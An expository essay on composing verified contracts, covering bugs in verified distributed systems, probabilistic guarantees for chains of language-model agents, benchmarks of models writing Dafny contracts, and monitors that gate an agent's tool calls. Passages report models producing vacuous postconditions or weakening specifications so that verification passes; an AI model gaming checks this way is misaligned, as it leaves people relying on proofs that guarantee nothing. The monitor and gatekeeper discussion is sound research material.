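Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar for *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). All three systems keep copies of data on several servers and have machine-checked proofs. The researchers read the code, tested it and simulated network and disk faults. They found 16 bugs, none in the protocols that the proofs covered.

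| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code for network communication | 5 | A server assumed that each request arrives in one piece, and crashed when one didn't |
| Code for disk storage | 3 | A server erased its old backup before the new one was safely on disk |
| Limits on memory or message size | 3 | A server crashed when another had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind |
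| Specifications | 2 | A test checked a condition that was always true at that point |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool accepted incorrect programs if incompatible libraries were installed |

The first three rows concern the *shim layer*, the mostly unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. It is a small part of what the proofs assume to be correct. In the 500,000-request case, the function that crashed came from verified code, but the proof didn't cover its memory use.

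One of Chapar's bugs came from an undischarged assumption. The published algorithm assumed a reliable network, but the implementation sent updates by a method that can lose or repeat them. Suppose the updates "the balance is 100" and "the balance is 40" reach a server in that order, and the network then repeats the first. Chapar's servers applied repeated updates again, so the balance on this server would return to 100. A gatekeeper that read it would approve another payment of 60, even though the algorithm and the network had both met their specifications.

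IronFleet's servers correctly ignored repeated requests, but the specification didn't require them to. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this feature by changing seven lines, and the modified code still passed verification. With this change, a repeated request to pay 60 could take 120 from an account, and if the account held 200, this wouldn't violate the minimum balance. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and that the program using the servers could filter out repeats itself. They added a comment saying so. Anyone proving something about a program that used the servers would have had to settle whether the servers or the program was responsible for filtering out repeats.

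Fonseca and colleagues built tests that can detect 13 of the 16 bugs. Some look for weak specifications by automatically disabling parts of a program and checking whether it still verifies. The study covered only three research prototypes and concentrated on their source code and specifications, so it may have missed faults in the operating system or the proof tools. Still, the study suggests that verification removed the kind of bug it targeted, because the researchers found many protocol bugs in comparable unverified systems.

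In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested C compilers with Csmith, which generates random programs and looks for ones that a compiler translates wrongly. They found bugs in the middle stages of every compiler they tested except CompCert, a result the seL4 Foundation quotes. After about six years of processor time, Csmith had found no wrong translations by the version of CompCert then under development.

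The seL4 Foundation says no functional defect has been found in seL4's verified code since the 2009 proof, despite hundreds of tests for every change and more than a decade of use. This is the developers' own account. They also report small defects in every kind of unverified code in the kernel, including violations of the proof's assumptions about the hardware and compiler.

Some of the missing proofs have since been finished. In March 2026 Heiser expected the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors by mid-year, and the seL4 Foundation has announced that the security proofs for that architecture are complete. Sillitoe (2026), in *Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis*, still lists the start-up code as unverified and the proof for several processors as unfinished, and argues that timing needs its own guarantee. Sison, in *Verification and cross-domain communication update*, reports progress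 on proving that programs can't leak secrets through timing, after a change of approach that stopped the new work from repeatedly breaking the existing correctness proofs.

The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes a bug on 32-bit Arm processors in the operations that maintain the cache, a small fast copy of recently used memory. A program could request maintenance on memory that was no longer mapped to an address. The kernel didn't check for this and could crash. The 2009 proof had assumed that cache operations don't affect the kernel's behaviour. Klein and colleagues noted that this was true only if the kernel used them correctly.

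## Probabilistic guarantees and dependent failures, from 2011

The seL4 proofs assume that the hardware behaves as modeled, but real hardware sometimes fails. Networks drop messages, and a language model generates text partly at random, so the same request can lead to a correct payment one day and a wrong one the next. Usually, we can show only that such components meet their guarantees with some probability. To combine these guarantees, we also need to know whether the components tend to fail together.

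### Contracts that hold with a probability

*Probabilistic Contracts* (Delahaye, Caillaud and Legay, 2011) extends assume-guarantee contracts to reliability (the chance that a run meets the contract) and availability (the share of time during which it does). The basic idea is easier to see in the earlier *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts* (Delahaye and Caillaud, 2008), which divides a component's inputs into random ones, with a known probability distribution, and others, which can take any value. A component satisfies a contract *with level* $\beta$ if, with probability at least $\beta$, the random inputs take values for which the component meets its guarantee regardless of the other inputs. A payment program that works whenever its link to the bank is up, which is 99% of the time, satisfies its contract with level 0.99.

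Delahaye and Caillaud prove that if two components satisfy their contracts with levels $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, their combination satisfies the combined contract with level $\beta_1\beta_2$. The theorem requires that the contracts share no random inputs, and the paper's definition of composition makes the two sets of random inputs independent. Two payment programs with separate links, each up 99% of the time, therefore reach a level of $0.99^2$, or about 0.98. If they share one link, the theorem doesn't apply, although both programs work whenever the link is up, which is 99% of the time.

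A language model fits this scheme if one treats the random numbers it draws as an input. *Probabilistic contracts for component-based design* instead lets the component itself take random steps. Nobody knows the distribution of a language model's mistakes in advance, so the probabilities have to come from tests.

### Three ways to combine 100 certificates

Suppose an agent takes $n$ actions. Let $G_i$ be the event that action $i$ meets its guarantee, and $p_i$ its probability. The *chain rule* gives the exact probability that all of them do:

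$$\Pr(G_1 \cap \dots \cap G_n) = \Pr(G_1)\ \Pr(G_2 \mid G_1)\ \cdots\ \Pr(G_n \mid G_1 \cap \dots \cap G_{n-1})$$

Each factor is the chance that an action succeeds given that all the earlier ones did. Few people have measured these conditional probabilities. If the actions succeed or fail independently, each factor is $p_i$, and the probability that they all succeed is the product of the $p_i$.

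The third formula needs no information about dependence. The share of runs in which something goes wrong can't exceed the sum of the separate failure rates, so

$$\Pr(G_1 \cap \dots \cap G_n) \ \ge\ \max\Big(0,\ 1 - \sum_i (1 - p_i)\Big)$$

This is the *Fréchet* or *Bonferroni* bound. For 100 actions with equal success rates, the results are:

| Success rate per action | Product, if independent | Floor without assumptions | Highest possible |
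|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9999 | 0.990 | 0.99 | 0.9999 |
| 0.999 | 0.905 | 0.90 | 0.999 |
| 0.99 | 0.366 | 0 | 0.99 |

Whether failures are independent hardly matters when they are rare enough, but it matters a great deal when each of 100 actions succeeds with probability 0.99. Every run contains a failure if each action fails in a different 1% of runs, but 99% of runs have none if all the actions fail in the same 1%.

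The product is also a valid lower bound without independence if the certificates are worst-case. That is, each action must succeed with probability at least $p_i$ from every state that satisfies its assumption, whatever happened earlier, and each guarantee must imply the next assumption. Each factor in the chain rule is then at least the corresponding $p_i$. An average success rate isn't enough, because an agent might read 99% of all invoices correctly but none from one supplier, and then spend a whole run on that supplier's invoices.

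### Two instances of one model

Varun Pratap Bhardwaj published the Agent Behavioral Contracts framework earlier in 2026. Its contracts contain preconditions, invariants and rules about matters such as spending and tool use. An agent must never break a *hard* constraint, but it may break a *soft* one if it recovers within a set number of steps. In tests of single agents with seven models, compliance with hard constraints ranged from 88% to 100%.

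For a chain of agents, the framework multiplies together the probabilities that each agent keeps its contract and that each handover goes right. Four agents at 0.95 and three handovers at 0.99 give about 0.79. This assumes that once a handover has gone right, the next agent's success doesn't depend on what happened inside the previous agent. The first paper stated this assumption but didn't test it.

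Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, fixed their hypotheses and sample sizes before generating any results, then ran 18,000 missions in which one agent handed its work to another. The tasks came from retail and finance, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction limit, and ordinary code scored the answers. The first agent always used the model mistral-small-24b. The second used the same model in 6,000 missions, a smaller model from the same vendor in another 6,000, and another vendor's model in the rest.

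| Second agent | Both failed | One failed | Neither failed | Both failed, as a share of missions with a failure | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 2,177 | 241 | 3,582 | 90.0% | 784 |
| Same vendor, other model | 2,289 | 823 | 2,888 | 73.6% | 131 |
| Other vendor | 1,987 | 514 | 3,499 | 79.4% | 107 |

The odds ratio is the odds that the second agent fails when the first has failed, divided by the odds that it fails when the first has succeeded. Independent agents would have an odds ratio of 1. Using a different model greatly reduced the ratio. Changing the vendor as well had no clear effect, because the difference between 131 and 107 could be due to chance.

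The share of joint failures is higher with a second vendor's model than with a second model from the same vendor, which Bhardwaj and colleagues attribute to the same-vendor model being smaller and weaker. It failed alone 757 times, which lowers the share of joint failures without making the two agents' mistakes any less related. They had registered a different statistic with the same flaw, and they disclose that they switched to the odds ratio after seeing the data. The comparison between the same model and a different vendor's model comes out the same way on both statistics.

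In a handover, the first agent's mistake can also cause the second's, so shared weaknesses may not fully explain why both fail. But two workers that used the same model, received their tasks separately and never saw each other's output still failed together in 83% to 85% of the missions in which either failed.

The experiment had only one substitute model in each condition, so it can't separate the effect of using a different model from the effect of using a better or worse one. The failure rates were also high, at 37% to 51% per agent. In a smaller test with the stronger grok-4.5 as the first agent, the rates fell to 1.7% for the first agent and 5.9% for the second. The second agent failed all 33 missions that the first agent failed, and 80 others.

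### Which way the error runs

Multiplying is safe in some systems and dangerous in others. For two components with success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$,

$$\Pr(\text{both succeed}) = p_1p_2 + c \qquad\qquad \Pr(\text{both fail}) = (1-p_1)(1-p_2) + c$$

where $c$ is the covariance of the two successes. It is positive when the components tend to fail together, and it is the same number in both formulas.

For two instances of mistral-small-24b, multiplying the measured rates predicts that both succeed in 38.1% of missions and both fail in 14.6%. In fact, both succeeded in 59.7% and both failed in 36.3%, so each prediction is 21.6 percentage points too low. Multiplying errs on the safe side if the task needs both agents, but it is dangerous if either agent's success would be enough, because it understates how often both fail.

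If the second agent had been added as a backup and had failed on the same missions, multiplying the two failure rates would predict that at least one agent succeeds 85.4% of the time. The actual figure would be 63.7%, barely better than the first agent's 60.6% alone. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that multiplication can be either too cautious or too optimistic, yet their registered hypothesis calls it "anti-conservative" for the two-agent handover, where it is too cautious.

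However, failures don't always occur together. Consider two payments of 60 from a balance of 100. If the order is random and each payment is safe only when it goes first, each is safe half the time, so multiplying the probabilities gives a 25% chance that both are safe. The true chance is zero, which is also the Fréchet bound. Multiplying can therefore be unsafe for actions that draw on a shared resource, even when every action has to succeed.

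### A floor from measured overlaps

The Fréchet bound is often useless for components that fail as often as these. For four components that each succeed with probability 0.75, it is exactly zero. Bhardwaj and colleagues raise the bound by measuring how often components succeed together.

Take three steps that each succeed in 60% of runs. The bound is zero, because the failure rates add up to more than 1. Now suppose tests show that each pair of steps succeeds together in 46.5% of runs. Among the 60% of runs in which step 1 succeeds, step 2 also succeeds in 46.5% of all runs, and so does step 3. These two groups of runs have to overlap in at least

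$$46.5\% + 46.5\% - 60\% = 33\%$$

of all runs, so all three steps succeed at least 33% of the time.

With more steps, a *linear program* does this calculation. Its unknowns are the probabilities of each pattern of successes and failures, and four steps have 16 such patterns. It finds the probabilities that fit the measurements and make complete success as unlikely as possible. The resulting minimum is the highest valid floor that can be computed from those measurements. To allow for sampling error, Bhardwaj and colleagues give each measurement a range, chosen so that all the ranges together contain the true values with 95% confidence.

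They applied this to 717 missions with four workers, which they treat as four stages although the workers ran side by side. The success rates of each worker and of all six pairs gave a lower bound of 0.2455, and adding the rates for the four groups of three raised it to 0.4116. All four workers succeeded in 53.3% of missions, and that figure alone would give a lower bound of about 0.50. The linear program is therefore useful when tests have covered only some combinations of components, but it isn't the best choice when all of them have been run together, as they were here.

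Filling the gap with a statistical model is riskier. For the three steps, a Gaussian copula, a standard model of dependence, matches the same single and pairwise rates and puts the chance that all three succeed at 39.2%. A chance of 33.0% fits the measurements equally well. Bhardwaj and colleagues simulated a system whose true rate was 33.0% and computed 95% lower bounds from the model. With 250 missions, the bound was at or below the true rate in only 36% of simulations. With 2,000, this fell to 1%, because the extra data narrowed the range around the model's incorrect estimate.

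### Three layers of checks

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, apply the chain rule to the checks around a single agent. In their example, a caregiver asks a robot to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18, check that the residents are well, bring water if needed and not disturb anyone who is resting. Its plan passes through three layers:

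- The *user layer* checks the plan against the instructions, policies and ethical rules before the robot observes anything. It rejects a plan to enter a room during rest hours.
- The *operational layer* uses sensor data to decide whether the robot may act in the present conditions. It blocks the visit to Room 15 because a clinical procedure is under way there.
- The *functional layer* controls the robot while it moves. It stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor.

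Each layer assumes what the previous layer guarantees. The operational layer assumes that the plan targets only authorised rooms, and the functional layer assumes that conditions are within the permitted range.

Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single layer could do all this, because the necessary information arrives at different times. Before the robot observes anything, nothing distinguishes a day when Room 15 is free from a day when it isn't. After the robot has observed the corridor, a resident may still step into it. The instructions must also be checked before the robot acts, since many physical actions are irreversible. Any design with fewer than three stages therefore either misses something or carries out the three checks inside one component.

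I find this convincing about timing, and the overdraft fits it well. When the gatekeeper approved the second payment, the balance of 40 that the payment would start from didn't exist yet. I find it less convincing about the number of layers. Under their definition, a single guardrail that checks at all three moments is a three-layer design with hidden boundaries, so no design could be a counterexample. The remaining reason to keep the layers separate is practical, since auditors can then estimate each one's success rate.

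In an illustrative example, the layers have success rates of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92. The Fréchet bound is 0.77 and the product is 0.787. If the user layer removes plans that would have caused trouble later, the other layers do better on the plans that remain. If their conditional success rates are 0.94 and 0.96, the chain rule gives 0.857.

Another of their formulas starts from 0.77 and adds 0.02, the chance they assign to two layers failing together, for each of the three pairs of layers, to get 0.83. They present this as a lower bound, but it exceeds 0.826, the exact value they calculate from the same rates. The formula doesn't count runs in which all three layers fail as failures, because it adds each one three times as a single failure and subtracts it three times as a joint failure. Adding 0.02 for only two of the three pairs gives 0.81, which is a valid lower bound.

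The figures 0.826 and 0.857 also can't both be right, because each is supposed to be the exact probability for the same robot. A joint failure rate of 0.02 implies that the operational layer succeeds on about 91.6% of the plans that the user layer handles correctly, but the chain-rule calculation uses 94%.

Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to estimate these rates reliably. Each step of an agent's run depends on the earlier ones, so the standard methods for independent trials don't apply, and the uncertainty grows as the layers are combined. Layers that rely on the same language model may also fail together. The floors would still hold in that case, but they would be too cautious, because all three layers have to succeed. The design also covers only one agent. Other agents can mislead it with messages that look harmless, and the user layer checks only the authority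 of a human's request.

### Long runs

These formulas describe the execution of one plan. If the robot succeeds with probability 0.857 on each plan, the lower bound on the probability that all of them succeed reaches zero at the seventh plan. Even if the plans are independent, the chance that ten in a row succeed is about 21%.

If the chance of failure at each step stays above some fixed level greater than zero, the chance of completing a run without failure approaches zero as the run gets longer. A more reliable component only delays this decline. If each action succeeds with probability 0.999 and failures are independent, the chance of a failure-free run falls below one half after 693 actions. Keeping that chance at 0.99 or higher over 100 actions requires a success rate of 0.9999 per action, and showing that rate by testing alone, with 95% confidence, takes about 30,000 trials without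 failure.

Some uncertainty doesn't grow with the length of the run. Suppose 100 payments each have a proof that relies on the same compiler, and we are 99% sure that the compiler is correct. All the proofs then apply with probability 0.99, as they would for 10,000 payments. A certificate that gives only the figure 0.99 doesn't show whether the risk recurs with every action or arises once for all of them.

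### Drift

A measured success rate also goes out of date. If the failure rate rises steadily from 0.1% to 1% over 100 actions, the lower bound on the probability of success is 0.45, but a certificate based on the initial rate would give 0.90. Bhardwaj and colleagues limit each certificate to the mix of tasks, model versions and arrangement of agents used in the measurement. A model upgrade invalidates the certificate, and they don't know how quickly it loses value as the tasks change.

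Their framework includes a theory of drift, with a score from 0 (no drift) to 1. In this theory, the average score stays below 1 if the contract's recovery mechanism corrects drift faster than it arises. But the score can't exceed 1 by definition, so this guarantees very little. The first paper's single-agent tests found scores below 0.27 over long sessions, but none of the new experiments measures the two rates that the theory depends on.

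They also offer a certificate for teams that watch results as they come in and stop testing when they look good. It works like a series of bets on the next mission's success. If the chance of success never exceeds a threshold, such as 80%, the probability that the winnings ever reach 20 times the stake is at most 5%. The team can therefore stop at any time and certify the system if the winnings have reached that level. The method uses the outcome of the whole system, so it needs no assumption about how the components' failures are related.

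However, this certificate is permanent once issued. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested their program with a successful start followed by 340 failures in a row, and the certificate correctly remained in force. Winning the bets is evidence only that the chance of success exceeded the threshold at some point, so a system can keep its certificate after it stops working.

Bensalem and colleagues suggest *robust contracts*, in which a small violation of the assumption weakens the guarantee by a proportionate amount. For a payment of 60, the change is easy to calculate, since a starting balance of 79 instead of 80 leaves 19 instead of 20. They acknowledge that nobody has a suitable measure of distance between plans written in ordinary language. For example, "Pay Smith" and "Pay Smyth" differ by one letter, but the money may go to a different person.

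## Contracts between functions written by language models, from 2025

Language models already write a lot of code, so it would help if they could also write contracts that fit together. Most tests of this use Dafny, a programming language from Microsoft Research with a built-in verifier. In Dafny, a programmer writes a precondition after the word *requires* and a postcondition after *ensures*, and adds loop invariants and assertions where the verifier needs help. The verifier then searches for the proof automatically. When one function calls another, the verifier uses the called function's contract and ignores its code, as Hoare proposed for procedures. (Dafny's own name for functions of this kind is "methods".)

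### Restoring the contracts in a chain

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced the benchmark DafnyCOMP in *Local Success Does Not Compose*. They took Python solutions to programming puzzles, kept those with fairly complicated control flow, and joined two to five of them into chains where each function's output is the next one's input. A language model translated 1,200 chains into Dafny piece by piece, correcting its work when the verifier rejected it. This produced 564 verified programs, of which Xu and colleagues kept 300.

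They then deleted every function's contract, but left the code, loop invariants and assertions in place. A model had to restore the contracts so that the verifier accepted the whole program. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, solving 7% of the programs within eight attempts. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 3.3%, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 2%, and the other ten models solved at most 1% each. The paper's headline average is 3.69%, but the thirteen rates in its table average about 1.3%.

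The published version (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds 100 programs whose calls branch instead of forming a chain. On the chains, it reports a best result of only 2% within eight attempts, with most models below 1%. On earlier single-function benchmarks, models reached more than 58%.

Composition explains only part of the gap between 58% and 2%. DafnyBench, one of the single-function benchmarks, removes the loop invariants and assertions but keeps the contracts, so it tests a different skill. Longer programs also give a model more chances to fail. If a model handled each function correctly 58% of the time, independently, it would complete a three-function program only about 20% of the time. The functions in DafnyCOMP also come from roughly the most complex 30% of their source.

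### A postcondition slightly too weak

Xu and colleagues sorted 900 failures from three families of models, using an automatic analysis and checking a tenth of the results by hand:

| Kind of failure | Share |
|---|---|
| Contracts that don't fit the functions around them | 39.2% |
| Code that contradicts its own annotations | 21.7% |
| Inductive arguments that break down | 14.1% |
| Syntax errors, timeouts and others | 25.0% |

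In one mismatch, a function correctly added up the digits of a number, but the model left out the postcondition that the result is at least 0. The next function required an input of at least 0. A sum of digits can't be negative, but the contract allowed any result, so the verifier rejected the program. Checking the first function alone would not have shown that the postcondition was needed. The payment contract that guaranteed only "at least 20" was also too weak for the function that followed it.

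The other two kinds of failure can happen within a single function. One model inserted the assertion that 0 is at least 1 into otherwise reasonable code. Other models wrote loop invariants that the next pass of the loop didn't preserve, or wrote recursive functions without showing that they terminate. So at most about two fifths of the failures clearly concern the boundaries between functions.

### Newer models and larger projects

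Xu and colleagues suggested in 2025 that the failures reflected a fundamental limitation of the models' architecture. All thirteen models date from 2025 or earlier, and later results make that explanation less likely. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 232 programs from DafnyComp, a set of translated contest problems that a partly overlapping group released in July 2025. The loop invariants were deleted as well as the contracts, which makes the task harder, but GPT-5.1 still produced a verified program for 22.8% of the problems within eight attempts. The two tests use different programs, and Huang and colleagues warn that models may have seen the DafnyComp programs in training, so the figures don't measure progress exactly.

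Models do far better when people supply the contracts. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) lets a model revise its work up to 20 times using the verifier's error messages, and checks that the model hasn't weakened the specification or told the verifier to assume what it should prove. On DafnyBench, this raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate from 68.5% in a single attempt to 92.7%. In another re-run of DafnyBench, reported in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), the best single model solved about 89% of the problems, and about 96% were solved by at least one model.

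*SKILLFORGE* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) starts from a description in ordinary language and has the model write the contract too. The system verified 91.6% of 178 mostly small tasks. When verification fails because of a gap in the specification, the system can add a clause, such as a precondition that an input is at least 0. This is legitimate if the description supports it, but each caller must then prove every added precondition. Small tasks have few callers, so they seldom show this extra work.

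In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) test agents on whole projects. They rewrote 43 multi-module software repositories in the proof assistant Lean, and wrote or translated 2,705 specifications for them. One specification, for a bank ledger, requires a new account to have a balance of zero. The agent must write the code and prove every specification. The strongest agent fully solved 27 of the 43 repositories, but proved none of the specifications in the hardest ones.

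| Test | Supplied | The model writes | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench | Code and contracts | Loop invariants and assertions | 92.7% |
| AxDafny's competition problems | Contracts | Code, invariants and assertions | 56.4% (28% of the hard ones) |
| DafnyCOMP, first version | Code, invariants and assertions | Contracts | 7% |
| DafnyCOMP, published chains | Code, invariants and assertions | Contracts | 2% |
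| Huang and colleagues' 232 programs | Code | Contracts and invariants | 22.8% |
| Vero | Specifications | Code and proofs across modules | 27 of 43 |

The models and the amount of feedback differ from row to row, so the table can't show how much harder it is to write contracts than proofs. In Vero, though, supplying the specifications didn't remove the problem of composition. The unsolved repositories were mostly those whose specifications describe invariants across modules, consistency in protocols, or specialised mathematics. The agents tried to prove each specification separately instead of building lemmas that several proofs could share. Such lemmas serve as intermediate contracts, and they were not supplied with the specifications.

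Letting agents choose the code helped on easier repositories, where they replaced a complicated algorithm with a simpler one that was easier to verify. On harder repositories, their rewrites sometimes broke proofs elsewhere. This can happen because a Lean proof can rely on a procedure's code, whereas in Hoare's approach callers rely only on its specification.

### A project where the contracts did compose

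Fang and Xiong (2026), in *Trustworthy Software Project Generation*, asked an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 to write a program that simulates a simple processor with 47 instructions. After receiving the requirements, the agent worked without human help. In 30 minutes it wrote 1,859 lines of specifications, code and proofs in the proof assistant Rocq and converted the code to C++.

The agent wrote a separate function for each instruction and specified what the function changes and what it leaves alone. For an instruction that jumps to a new address and saves the old position in a register, the specification fixes the new address and the saved value and requires the memory and all other registers to stay the same. The agent then combined the functions into one that carries out any instruction. It proved that each step keeps the number of registers at 32 and the first register at zero, and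 that instructions that don't deal with memory leave it unchanged. By induction, there are still 32 registers and the first is still zero after any sequence of instructions.

This is evidence that a current model can write contracts that compose, but the project suits the method unusually well. Every instruction starts from the same kind of state and preserves the same invariants, so the project's functions, unlike those in a DafnyCOMP chain, don't need postconditions tailored to whichever function comes next.

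The guarantee covers the core of the program but not the code that handles input and output, which has no proof, and it assumes that the conversion to C++ is correct. The complete program passed 265 tests written by a language model and ran on 98.2 million automatically generated inputs without crashing. When the agent used Dafny instead of Rocq, it didn't finish verification in 30 minutes. Fang and Xiong attribute this to feedback, because Rocq shows exactly which goals remain when a proof fails, whereas Dafny's solver often ran out of time.

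### Proofs of almost nothing

Most of these scores count programs that a verifier accepts, which can mean very little if the model also chooses what to prove. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced a published method in which a model writes a program in Dafny, verifies it and translates it to Python. They ran it with Claude Opus 4.7 ten times on each of the 164 simple programming tasks in HumanEval. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the 1,640 programs, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, so Dafny had checked properties such as termination but nothing about the program's answer.

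The prompt probably explains much of this. Its example program had test cases but no postcondition. Dafny assumes during verification that such tests succeed, and checks them when the program runs. The experiment didn't separate the prompt's effect from the model's.

Vempaty and colleagues emphasise another figure, that only 1.9% of accepted programs had a postcondition referring to a predicate or function defined in a separate specification. This is a weaker measure of emptiness, because it excludes a good postcondition such as "the result is twice the input" if it's written directly in the contract, and includes a reference to a predicate that is always true.

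An empty contract does no harm if no other component relies on the program, but it guarantees nothing to a component that does. A payment with no postcondition wouldn't even guarantee the "at least 20" that was already too weak for a second payment. A contract is also useless if its precondition is never true, because Dafny accepts any code for the function but can never verify a call to it.

Verifying a function's callers can reveal that its contract is empty. In DafnyCOMP, a missing postcondition in the middle of a chain usually makes the next call fail verification. No call follows the last function, so its postcondition could be empty and the program could still pass.

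Requiring each postcondition to refer to a separate specification doesn't ensure that the postcondition is correct. Vempaty and colleagues built a system that rejects any component that doesn't meet this requirement, and tested it on two sets of programming problems in Rust. Of the programs in which every component had passed, 11.48% failed hidden tests on the first set (124 of 1,080) and 14.82% on the second (229 of 1,545). They caution that some of these failures may come from the translation or the tests instead of the specifications.

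The remaining 1,316 programs on the second set had valid proofs and passed the hidden tests. Vempaty and colleagues then checked the contracts themselves, in part by turning each postcondition into a small program and testing whether it accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones. Only 535 contracts, or 41%, passed. The code for the others apparently worked, but a caller relying on the contract might not have been able to prove something true about that code. IronFleet's specification, written by people, had a similar gap about repeated requests.

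A contract can also describe the answer fully but omit something else the caller needs. Breen and colleagues ran 127 of their verified solutions to easy and medium competition problems under the original time and memory limits. Of these, 38 passed and 89 exceeded a limit, but none gave a wrong answer. The specifications didn't cover running time, so the agent was free to choose slow algorithms that were easier to verify.

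### Training models to write stricter contracts

Huang and colleagues reward a model for contracts that rule out wrong results. They run a program on some inputs, record the outputs and replace them with outputs the program can't produce for those inputs. For example, a function that finds the largest number in a list returns 5 for 3, 1, 4, 1, 5. The false outputs for this list are 14, 100 and 3. A contract that guarantees only that the result is at least as large as every number in the list rejects 3 but accepts 14 and 100. If the contract also requires the result to be in the list, it rejects all three. If the verifier accepts the program, the model's reward increases with the number of false outputs its contract rejects.

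After this training, a model with 7 billion parameters could verify 16.8% of the 232 programs within eight attempts, up from 11.2%. Training that instead rewarded the model only for contracts at least as strong as a reference contract reached 14.2%. Huang and colleagues explain that a stricter contract for one function lets the verifier accept the functions that call it. A smaller model verified fewer programs when trained without the reward for strictness, which supports this explanation. When trained without the reward for passing verification, the smaller model wrote contracts that rejected more false outputs, but many were too strict for the code to meet, so it verified fewer programs than before the training.

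Some of the reference contracts were flawed too. The contract for a function that checks whether a list contains an item guaranteed that the item is there if the function returns true, but nothing if it returns false. Code that always returns false would therefore satisfy it.

Zeng, Che and colleagues (2026) argue in *VeriEquivBench* that the difficulty of judging specifications is holding the whole field back. The false outputs help with only part of that difficulty. They come from running the code, so they show how closely a contract describes what the code does, even if the code is wrong. If a bug makes the payment program take 61 instead of 60, the training rewards a contract that guarantees 61, and every later proof will be valid but rely on the wrong amount.

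## Contracts for an AI agent's sequence of actions, from 2025

A verifier can read a function's code before the function runs. An AI agent usually picks its next tool call after it sees the result of the last one, so there is no finished program to read beforehand. A gatekeeper instead checks each action as the agent proposes it, but it still needs a description of what the action will do.

Dalrymple and colleagues, who proposed such an architecture in 2024, rank these descriptions of the world by how much safety each would provide. At level 0 there is no world model, and assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data. At level 3, human experts have audited the whole model. At level 4, the model comes with a proof that it correctly simplifies the laws of physics. One system can mix levels, with a strict model of its own sensors and a looser one of the people around it. The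 paper suggests listing a set of possible human behaviours and requiring the specification to hold for all of them, instead of predicting what anyone will do.

ARIA (2025), the British agency that funds the Safeguarded AI programme, described it as a £59 million attempt to show how a "gatekeeper" AI could reduce the risks of other AI agents. Dalrymple's programme invited teams to try the gatekeeper in energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications. It has since turned towards cybersecurity and microelectronics, where much of what must be modelled is software or circuits. Other researchers have built gatekeepers for a much smaller domain, an agent's tool calls and their results.

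### Why the checker needs a memory

Suppose a rule forbids an agent to send messages after it has read a file. In one run the agent sends a message, and in another it reads a file and then sends the same message. The rule allows the first message and forbids the second, but a checker that examines only the proposed call has to treat them the same way. It must either block every message or allow a message that could leak the file's contents. Limits on totals cause the same problem. Under a spending limit of 80, a payment of 60 is allowed the first time but not the second.

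Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), describes a checker with a memory as a *security automaton*. It has a set of states, and each state has a rule for which steps it allows and which state comes next. The rule about messages needs only two states. The automaton starts in "no file read", which allows every step. Reading a file moves it to "file read", which allows every step except sending. If the program attempts a step that the current state doesn't allow, the monitor stops the program.

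The monitor can discard any information that does not affect which later steps are acceptable. For the spending limit, it must store the running total but not the order of the payments. Some rules require memory that grows without limit, such as one that a variable must always equal the sum of its earlier values, though Schneider doubts that this matters for real security policies.

A gatekeeper that reads the bank balance before each payment uses the account as its record of past payments. This works only if every approved payment has already been deducted from the balance. In the overdraft, at least one had not been, so the gatekeeper has to record what it has approved as well as what the bank has paid.

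Schneider proved that monitors of this kind can enforce only safety properties. A monitor sees one run, so it can't enforce secrecy, which depends on what other runs were possible. It also sees only the steps taken so far, so it can't enforce liveness. In his example, once a seller has taken a customer's payment, the only step allowed is to provide the service. The monitor can block every other step, but it can't prevent the seller from stopping before providing the service.

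Even some safety properties cannot be enforced by a monitor, because it can only halt the program. For example, "Nobody waits more than ten seconds for the printer" is a safety property because any violation happens at a definite moment. But halting the program cannot prevent the violation, since time keeps passing for whoever is waiting.

If several monitors observe the same run, the run satisfies all their rules, because each monitor only removes runs and removing runs never breaks a safety property. This depends on the monitors observing every relevant step and on the program being unable to alter their memory. Observing every relevant step is hard with an agent, which may be able to send a message with an email tool, a shell command or a web request, so a rule about sending has to cover them all.

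### Checking a plan before it runs

A monitor can block an agent's bad step when the agent has no acceptable step left to take. Soteria, a system built by He and colleagues, therefore has the agent write a plan, which a verifier checks before the first tool call.

Besides a contract for each tool, Soteria has policy rules that cover the sequence of calls. In an airline example, a customer asks the agent to cancel a reservation, and one rule is that the agent must first check that no flight on it has been flown:

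$$\forall c : \mathrm{Cancel}\ \ \exists c' : \mathrm{NoFlown}\ \ \big(c' \prec c\ \wedge\ c'.\mathit{id} = c.\mathit{id}\ \wedge\ c'.\mathit{result} = \mathit{true}\big)$$

Here $c' \prec c$ means that call $c'$ came before call $c$. Another rule allows a cancellation within 24 hours of booking.

The plan is a *guarded transition system*, a graph whose nodes are stages of the work and whose arrows are tool calls. An arrow can carry a *guard*, a condition on the data collected so far. The agent's first plan for the cancellation goes as follows:

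1. Look up the reservation.
2. Compute the number of hours since the booking, *hrs*.
3. If *hrs* is at most 24, go to step 4. Otherwise, stop without cancelling.
4. Cancel the reservation.

The verifier moves through the graph and carries along a formula for everything known at each stage, the *symbolic state* $\Sigma$. At the start, it contains only the plan's inputs. An arrow with guard $g$ that calls tool $a$, with postcondition $Q_a$, adds both:

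$$\Sigma(s') = \Sigma(s) \wedge g \wedge Q_a$$

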